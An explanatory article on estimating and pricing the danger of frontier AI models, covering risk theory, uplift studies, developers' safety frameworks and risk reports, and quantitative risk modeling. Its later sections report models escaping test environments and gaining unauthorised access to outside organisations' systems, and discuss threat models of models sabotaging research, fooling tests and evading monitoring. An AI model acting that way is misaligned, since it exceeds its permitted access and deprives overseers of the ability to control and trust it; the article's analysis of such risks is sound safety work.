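# Measuring and pricing the danger of frontier AI models, and how warnings of danger shape demand for government action

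## What does it mean to measure or price the danger of an AI model?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is general-purpose, meaning that the same model can write prose and computer code, answer science questions and do many other tasks. Several developers, the companies that train these models and decide whether to release them, say that the models could contribute to catastrophes. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack the computers behind essential services, or it might act against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Measuring that danger means estimating how likely such harms are and how bad they would be. Pricing it means finding a sum of money for which somebody would agree to bear the loss. Most of the ideas needed for both tasks predate AI and come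 from nuclear engineering, insurance and economics.

The models that count as frontier AI change over time. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, none of which would qualify now. They also note that the British government's definition first referred to "today's most advanced models" and later dropped "today's", so that the standard rises with the technology. A danger estimate therefore goes out of date quickly, because the next model may be able to do things the last one could not.

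### What "release" covers

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can release a model by handing out the weights, or by only letting people send requests to machines the developer controls. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also matters who gets access, for what purposes and when.

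| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who obtains a copy | Nothing about copies already made |
| Paid access | Customers, through the developer's service | Monitor use, filter requests, block users, withdraw the model |
| Limited preview | Users whom the developer selects | The same, with fewer users to watch |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | Keep the model, restrict it further or release it |

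Open-weight release differs from other forms of deployment because nobody can reverse it. Users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and by default the developer does not see what they do with it. Google was more cautious in September 2026, when it gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Internal use attracts less attention but still carries some danger, since staff may already rely on the model and a thief could copy it. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and they see a widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it.

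The developer makes the decision mainly because it holds the weights, sees the test results first and, in most places, needs nobody's permission. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. But in June 2026 OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the US government's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), and Anthropic brought back its Mythos 5 model for a small group of users only after the government had lifted restrictions on it. An executive order that month provided for federal vetting of up to 30 days before a public release, but described developers' participation as voluntary.

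### Capability, hazard, risk and price

People often use "capability," "hazard," "risk" and "price" interchangeably. A capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone is harmed. Finding software flaws, for example, is a capability that helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. A hazard is a source of danger, here the possibility that criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The risk is how likely that is combined with how bad it would be, given who has access to the model and which safeguards are in place. The price is what someone such as an insurer would charge to cover the loss.

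The distinction between hazard and risk comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a paper by two engineering consultants that risk analysts still use. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth. In their view, safeguards reduce a risk but never eliminate it.

A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions:

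1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it happens, what are the consequences?

Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the full list of triplets, R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}. A hazard is the same list without the probabilities. So the statement that a model could help a terrorist make a weapon describes a hazard. It describes a risk only if it also includes how likely that is.

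A common shortcut boils the list down to one figure, the expected loss. Multiply each scenario's probability by its damage and add up the results:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Multiplying the yearly probability of a harm by its damage in euros gives an expected loss in euros per year, as TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains. For example, a hypothetical fraud scheme with a 1 in 10 chance each year of costing €10 million has an expected loss of €1 million a year. So does a disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of costing €100 billion. A company could absorb the fraud out of its earnings, but the disaster could ruin it and many others. Kaplan and Garrick reject the phrase "probability times consequence" for this reason. They would keep the full curve, which gives the chance of suffering at least each level of damage, and add further curves around it to show how unsure the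 analyst is.

### What a model adds

Measuring the danger of a model means estimating its uplift, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk. Even a correct estimate of the risk of a biological attack would not measure uplift, because people could attempt such attacks before the model existed. If a model answers a question about a dangerous toxin and a search engine answers it equally well, the uplift is close to zero, whatever the answer contains.

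Uplift is hard to infer from a model's test scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a loss) to 2.62.

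On biology problems that people solve at a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study had just 57 participants, but even the low end of the range, 2.63, is a large effect. The most likely reason for the difference is that models can supply knowledge and reasoning but not manual skill. Both studies tested models from 2025, so neither establishes how much current models help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a review from July 2026, still describes biological uplift as close to its ceiling at the stage of forming ideas but less clear at later stages. For cyberattacks, it finds a more regular pattern, with success rising as models become more capable.

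Every uplift figure also depends on its baseline. A developer can compare its model with the world before such models existed, or with models that rivals have already released. The second baseline can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest American developers, calls "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of some harm by 5 percent, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63 percent. Quantitative risk models, such as the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), therefore fix a baseline with little or no AI before experts estimate the uplift.

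### Known odds and unknown odds

Some dangers are easy to price. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the example of champagne makers, who lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting. They know the share, so they treat the loss as a cost, like labour, and pass it on to the buyer. Similarly, nobody can predict which house will burn, but a fire insurer that covers many houses can predict its total losses well enough to set a premium.

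Knight used "risk" for cases where the odds can be measured, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with similar ones and count how often each outcome occurs. Catastrophe from a frontier model is mostly a matter of uncertainty in this sense, because the models change within months and attackers adapt to safeguards. American aviation rules can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, because engineers have long records of how parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from experts' judgement.

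A few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the risk of one. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p* and stays constant, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were 53 percent, four years without a catastrophe would still happen about one time in twenty. Four such years are therefore good evidence against a yearly risk much higher than 50 percent, but weak evidence about smaller risks. In practice, *p* does not stay constant either, since each new model may change it.

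Kaplan and Garrick would not accept that missing data rules out a probability. For them a probability expresses a degree of belief, and it is needed most when data is scarce. To say that an event has a probability of 0.632 is to be as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Knight is closer to this view than his distinction suggests. He concedes that a person who faces a single decision will treat a guess much as he treats known odds. Guesses and known odds differ when many cases are pooled. An insurer can misjudge the risk to every single house and still estimate the total losses on ten thousand of them accurately, because the errors tend to cancel. If the estimate for a single catastrophe that strikes everybody or nobody is wrong, there are no other cases to offset the error.

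### Good enough to rank, too weak to price

Suppose specialists put the yearly chance of danger A between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and that of danger B between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Either would cost €10 billion. A ranks above B wherever the truth lies within those ranges, and a developer with one safety team knows where to send it. The order would survive even if the specialists had made all their figures ten times too high. A price is far less forgiving. The expected loss from A runs from €10 million to €100 million a year, and an insurer that charged €20 million might be collecting twice what it needs or a fifth of it. (Ranking has its limits too. Where the ranges overlap, or where one danger brings many small accidents and the other a rare enormous one, the order depends on how much worse people think the enormous one is.)

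The other obstacle, which better odds would not remove, is that the developer does not bear the whole loss. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who choose to impose it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. In another invented case, a release earns its developer €50 million a year and carries an expected loss of €200 million. The developer would have to pay €20 million of that loss, so it comes out €30 million ahead. Other people bear the remaining €180 million, and the developer's accounts do not show whether the model's benefits to them are worth it. A sum that is correct for the developer can therefore be far too low for society, which is one reason to look at what insurance and liability law can add.

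### Three audiences for an estimate

The developer needs an estimate before release to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is below the company's limit, and which further safeguard would lower it most. A ranking with rough ranges can often be enough. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk estimates inform these decisions but not dictate them, because the estimates are still unreliable. They also warn that a fixed limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Developers' policies rely mostly on tests of capability rather than on risk estimates.

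Regulators, insurers, business customers and independent researchers need to see the scenarios, test results, baseline and width of the range behind a risk estimate. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They conclude that risk depends on what the observer knows, and that two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate. Outsiders who cannot see the developer's evidence have to take its estimate on trust. Insurers also need a loss rate they can defend and a limit on what they might have to pay.

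Members of the public would bear much of the external cost, and they cannot run the tests themselves. They need to know how likely and how severe the harm is, in terms they can compare with other dangers. They also need to know who produced the figure, what that person or company stands to gain from it, and what the public gets in return for the risk. Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option whose costs and benefits people can compare with the alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build these models, says that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public debate as well as the developers' judgement.

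## How do developers grade the danger of their own models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each publish a policy for judging how dangerous their models are and what to do about it. All three policies follow much the same procedure. The company chooses the disasters that worry it most and tests whether a model could contribute to them. It compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It then adds any safeguards the policy requires, judges the residual risk (the risk that remains with them in place), and decides whether to go ahead.

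Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish such documents, but the companies still choose their own thresholds.

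Numbers enter this procedure mostly at the testing stage:

| Step | Where a number can enter | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose threat scenarios | A minimum of deaths or damage | Which disasters belong on the list |
| Test capabilities | Scores and success rates | Whether the test resembles the real threat |
| Compare with a threshold | A few thresholds contain figures | Whether the evidence shows that the model has crossed |
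| Add safeguards | The share of attacks that a filter blocks | Whether a determined attacker would get through |
| Judge residual risk | Seldom anywhere | How likely and how bad the remaining harm is |
| Decide | Seldom anywhere | Whether the benefits justify the risk |

### Choosing the disasters

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the severe harm the company wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this definition specifies the damage *x* but not the probability *p*, so a reader can't tell from it whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm.

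Anthropic gives no such figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and asks readers to take the term in its plain meaning. For one of its thresholds, its rough yardstick is harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

Developers also track different dangers, and a danger missing from a developer's list gets no grade, however large it is. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind also covers models that manipulate people on a large scale. Anthropic has four categories: known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models (those that act against the intentions of the people in charge) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its list omits cyberattacks by criminals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,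 in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds this odd. He can see the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice.

### Thresholds

Several thresholds use a baseline fixed in time, which guards against the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned of. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023, where a team with millions of dollars would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can take that specialist's place.

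These definitions are more precise than "dangerous", but a test score alone doesn't determine whether a model meets them. Someone still has to decide when help becomes "meaningful", or how much of a specialist's work a model can do.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the change. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes methods three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would have to bring roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). One way to cross OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is similar. A generation's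 worth of improvement would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace would have to last for several months.

In July 2026 Anthropic changed its doubling test. If research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools bring it back to the old pace, the tools have doubled the speed of research compared with a world without them. Under the revised test, the model still has not crossed the threshold, because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no strong ground for expecting that. This is a defensible thing to watch for, but it is different from uplift, which is how much a model adds to the pace of research.

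### When tests saturate

A test saturates when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation matters more for safety than for ranking products because developers have relied on such tests to rule out danger.

Suppose a dangerous model would pass a biology test 99 percent of the time and a harmless one 20 percent of the time. The harmless model is then 80 times as likely to fail as the dangerous one, so a failure is strong evidence of safety. Now suppose harmless models improve until they pass 95 percent of the time. Both kinds of model are then about equally likely to pass, so a pass gives the company almost no evidence of whether its model is dangerous.

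According to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026), its models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly from those tests that the risk is low. It does not think the results show that the risk is high either. A slower and more realistic study, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, could give stronger evidence, but Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this type and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

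The tasks that Anthropic used to measure automated research had also saturated by August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The remaining measures give conflicting results. Mowshowitz compares two of them for Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had released. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he puts at about a month of progress. He suspects the index understates Model 2's capability, because Anthropic may not have trained it for general use. Choosing which figure to believe takes judgment, and neither is a probability of harm.

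### Safeguards and the decision

Anthropic's main safeguards for known weapons are classifiers, AI filters that screen requests and answers during a conversation. It also vets the users it exempts from the filters, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects the model's weights against theft. Testers can count how many attacks get through a filter, but they cannot test attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the judgement about the remaining risk goes beyond the measurements.

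At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They send their reasoning to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must also approve any outside reviewers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to its own governance bodies. At all three companies, the people who weigh the danger work for or oversee the company that profits from the release.

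### What happens when a rival does less

All three companies make some of their requirements depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its revised 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends its protective measures to the whole field and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others follow.

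Some of Anthropic's safety commitments now depend on what its competitors do. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of competitors. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists, one of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and one of stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development to meet the stricter standard only if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor has strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed them, delaying development if necessary. Both promises are limited to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold or, for the first promise, are about to cross it.

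Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess. Safeguards are most likely to erode in such a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic defends these clauses by arguing that a single company's restraint may achieve little. It reasons that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one sets the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This could well be true, but every developer can use the same argument at once, and each would be judging its rivals' safeguards from the outside. Anthropic has added a check for decisions it justifies largely on the grounds that its own models add little to a high total risk. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report,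 and Anthropic must publish its analysis of the competition.

### The February grades

Anthropic brings all this together in its Risk Reports, which cover the company's models as a whole, including some that it uses only internally, and end with a judgement about the remaining risk. A system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model, covers only that release. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) graded four dangers, mostly by looking at Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

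| Category | Anthropic's main reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside an organisation | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, and too little skill at deception to spoil the evidence | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | The model is far from able to do all the work | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model knows a lot, but filters and other safeguards limit misuse | Very low but not negligible |
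| New chemical or biological weapons | The model cannot yet help well-resourced teams enough, nor make up for what novices lack | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The grades rest on different kinds of argument. For automated research and new weapons, Anthropic argued that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, which will stop being true if models keep improving. For known weapons, it conceded that the model had much of the knowledge and relied on safeguards. New weapons got the worst grade of the four even though Anthropic thought the model could not yet help much. It described that threat as inherently uncertain and its potential damage as far greater than that of COVID-19.

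The sabotage argument is the most elaborate. A model used for much of a company's technical work might tamper with safety research, hide flaws in code or spoil the training of its successors. Anthropic argued that earlier models and its training methods gave it little reason to expect dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, and that tests had found none. A deceptive model might have fooled the tests, but Anthropic argued that this one lacked the ability to do so. Finally, it argued that serious sabotage would probably require skill at long software projects and at reasoning without a written trace, and that the model was limited in both.

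Anthropic concluded from the four grades that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it named was that continued development keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. Its summary does not quantify either side. The conclusion may be right, but a company that counts its own place at the frontier as a benefit to society will find it hard to conclude that its work fails the test.

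### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic gradually raised its grade for sabotage risk during 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at very low but higher than for previous models. In June, the system card for Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, gave the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. This was a small drafting error, and Anthropic's correction of June 25 (2026) changed the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, "low" became the official grade, though readers could not tell from the two words alone how much had changed.

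Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, made the change official. Anthropic had renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and rebuilt the argument. It now counts processing inside a model as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for Claude.

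Anthropic divides the danger into three parts. There is misalignment that it already knows about. There is unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, which it calls pervasive, and there is unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part the risk is a product:

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm which nobody prevents

Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, because experience with earlier models is evidence against it and testing would probably have revealed it. It is less confident about misalignment that depends on context, since a test may never recreate that context, but it still expects the harm to be low. It also thinks monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases.

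Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they do badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic concedes that if it is wrong about this, many of its other claims fail too. This makes the number of barriers less reassuring. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand, but if a single hidden ability defeats all three, they fail together about as often as a model has that ability.

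Anthropic wrote that the claims together would support a grade of "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. On July 21, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

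Greater uncertainty alone should raise a risk grade, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. With 1 percent doubt about the argument, the overall chance is about 1 in 9,000. With 10 percent doubt, it is about 1 in 1,000. The risk is then about nine times as high, even though the company's best guess is still 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

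Mowshowitz agrees with the higher grade for much the same reason, but points out that it could not have been lower, because the overall risk includes the risk of someone deliberately sabotaging training to misalign the model, which Anthropic separately rates as "low". He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour as reliably as it assumes, since it found the three intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

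Anthropic's safeguards against weapons were also weaker than it had believed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological-weapons filters had not covered conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges, for eleven months. Anthropic raised its February risk grade for known weapons, though no higher than "low". The gap's potential harm was limited because it involved contractors and not the general public. But the February grade had depended on safeguards, and Anthropic had been wrong about where they were switched on, an error that better tests of the model would not have caught.

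Anthropic raised its risk grade for automated research from "very low" in the February table to "low" in August, and held the new grade with less confidence. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code in the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic thought that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. The independent evaluation group METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

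No third Risk Report appears to have come out by early December 2026. The policy calls for one every three to six months, so the next is due by the middle of February 2027.

### Do the reports quantify risk?

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The reports contain many numbers, including test scores, and the August report defines risk as an expected harm, which is a quantity. In the February report, Anthropic gives priority to sabotage scenarios that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more. The absolute size of that increase depends on the starting likelihood. An increase of half adds 1 in 2,000 if the starting likelihood is 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 20 if it is 1 in 10.

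The grades are given in words rather than numbers, as are the claims that feed into the August formula. Anthropic calls severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and the harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One careful reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and assume that half of the harm would get through. Another might take it to mean 1 in 10,000 and assume that 30 percent would. Multiplying the two factors gives 1 in 200 for the first reader and about 1 in 33,000 for the second, a more than 150-fold difference, though both readings are consistent with the text. Mowshowitz accepts the decomposition as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because he does not know how anyone would add up the harm.

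"Quantify" is too strong a word for what Anthropic has published. Each entry in Kaplan and Garrick's list includes a scenario, its probability and the damage it would cause. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe scenarios in detail, but they are vague about damage and use adjectives for probability. They can support a ranking, and they show that Anthropic considers misalignment a greater danger than it did in February. A regulator could not tell from the grades whether the risk was below a numerical limit. Researchers have built models that quantify such chains of events, but the companies do not base their grades on them.

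These limitations don't make Anthropic's reports worse than its rivals'. OpenAI also uses verbal grades, "High" and "Critical", and they describe a model's capability rather than the risk left after safeguards. Readers of Anthropic's reports can at least see its argument about the remaining risk and challenge each step, as Mowshowitz did.

### Confidence and flexibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objects that these policies imply a confidence nobody can justify. A company that ties a safeguard to a threshold implies that it will recognise the danger when it arrives and that the safeguard will be enough. Events in 2026 partly support this objection. Anthropic admits that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it learned of the intrusions and the missing filters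 only after the fact.

Anthropic replies that it tried stricter rules and they worked badly. Its first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, but the company found that nobody could measure the margin with confidence. Because the policy required tests every three months, staff focused on testing often rather than testing well. Fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise alarms over harmless models, and fixed lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid. Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution when the evidence was unclear. In May 2025 it switched on its stronger protections against weapons misuse without proof that its models needed them.

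This view has some merit, because nobody had written a rule about contractors' conversations, and it took judgement to see that they should change a grade. Mowshowitz expects that the company would rewrite a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that looked harmless, and that it would be just as ready to hold back a model that was obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer companies to honour the thresholds they have set, since people under pressure to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule should not apply.

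Anthropic's change to its automated-research threshold took effect on July 8, and METR's doubts concern the models Anthropic had a week later. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the change, and METR agrees that the risk was low, so the change doesn't prove bad faith. But when a company sets and revises its own threshold, outsiders have trouble telling whether a revision clarifies the threshold or weakens it.

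### A number from training

A common measure would make it harder for each company to move its own line. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in "Perplexity and Intelligence". He suggested using a metric from training as a basis for limits that all developers would share. The title points to perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. For a text of *N* words it is

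perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. A better one that gives each of them 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. (In practice models predict fragments of words, so a fair comparison needs the same texts and an adjustment for how each model divides them.)

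Such a number has advantages as a tripwire. Developers already compute it before any release, and it can keep falling long after a model can answer every question on a biology exam. It also depends less on the company's opinion of its own work than a threshold of "meaningful help" does.

But perplexity measures only part of a model's capability, and it doesn't account for who has access to the model, which safeguards are in place or how much damage an attack would do. A model that runs behind filters for a few hundred vetted users has the same perplexity as a copy that anyone can download, even though their risks differ. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model could do with later training, better tools or more time to work on a problem, any of which can make it more dangerous without improving its predictions. Developers could use a shared limit on perplexity to decide when to stop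 and examine a model, but they would still have to work out how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would cause.

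## Can the expected harm from a model be calculated?

The expected harm from a model can be calculated by multiplying the number of attacks it makes possible by their chance of success and the damage a successful attack would cause. Nobody has measured most of these inputs for frontier models, so specialists have to estimate them, and the errors in their estimates multiply too. The results so far help to compare dangers and to find the steps where an attack is likely to fail, but the ranges are too wide to put a price on the harm.

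SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, published a full method for calculating a model's expected harm in December 2025 and tried it on cyberattacks. Its researchers object that capability thresholds measure only the source of a danger, so a company that relies on them can't tell how much harm its safeguards prevent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the causes that lead from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which adds a likelihood and a severity. These two steps apply Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, probabilities and damages to AI.

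### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack five times a year. Two percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million. Then

expected harm per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Now a developer releases a model that attracts more groups, speeds up their work and makes them better at it.

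| Input | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $3 million | $3 million |
| Successful attacks each year | 20 | 96 |
| **Expected harm each year** | **$60 million** | **$288 million** |

The uplift is $228 million a year. No change in the table is larger than a doubling, but together the changes make the harm 4.8 times as large.

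Errors grow in the same way. If each of the three inputs that changed may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the second total could be as low as $36 million or as high as about $2.3 billion. The low end is below the harm without AI, so in that extreme case the model would not have increased the harm.

All three inputs are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction, and a Monte Carlo simulation can show how unlikely this is. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose each estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of two of the truth and is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose also that the three errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then 90 percent of the results fall between about $87 million and $960 million,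 and fewer than 2 percent fall below $60 million.

The average result is about $376 million, well above the $288 million from multiplying the best guesses. Doubling a loss adds more than halving it takes away, so multiplying best guesses usually gives an estimate that is too low.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's method is a more careful version of this multiplication. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

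**Scenarios.** Analysts first decide which attacks to model. For cyberattacks, combining types of attacker, target and method can give 560 possibilities. Analysts drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI is likely to change. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They included two pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims.

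**Factors.** Next they split each scenario into the four inputs from the worked example. They usually break the chance of success down further, into the steps of the attack. For cyberattacks they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 kinds of objective. If an attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing the ones before it. If any one of several independent routes would do, it is

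P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

The 2 percent in the worked example could come from three necessary steps with chances of 50, 40 and 10 percent. A model that doubled the last chance would raise the total to 4 percent. A defence that halved any of the three would halve the expected harm, so a defender can look for the step that is easiest to obstruct.

Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes estimation easier and shows where a model helps. But a detailed list of steps can leave out a route that an expert considering the attack as a whole would have allowed for. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined figure may not match any attack that could really happen.

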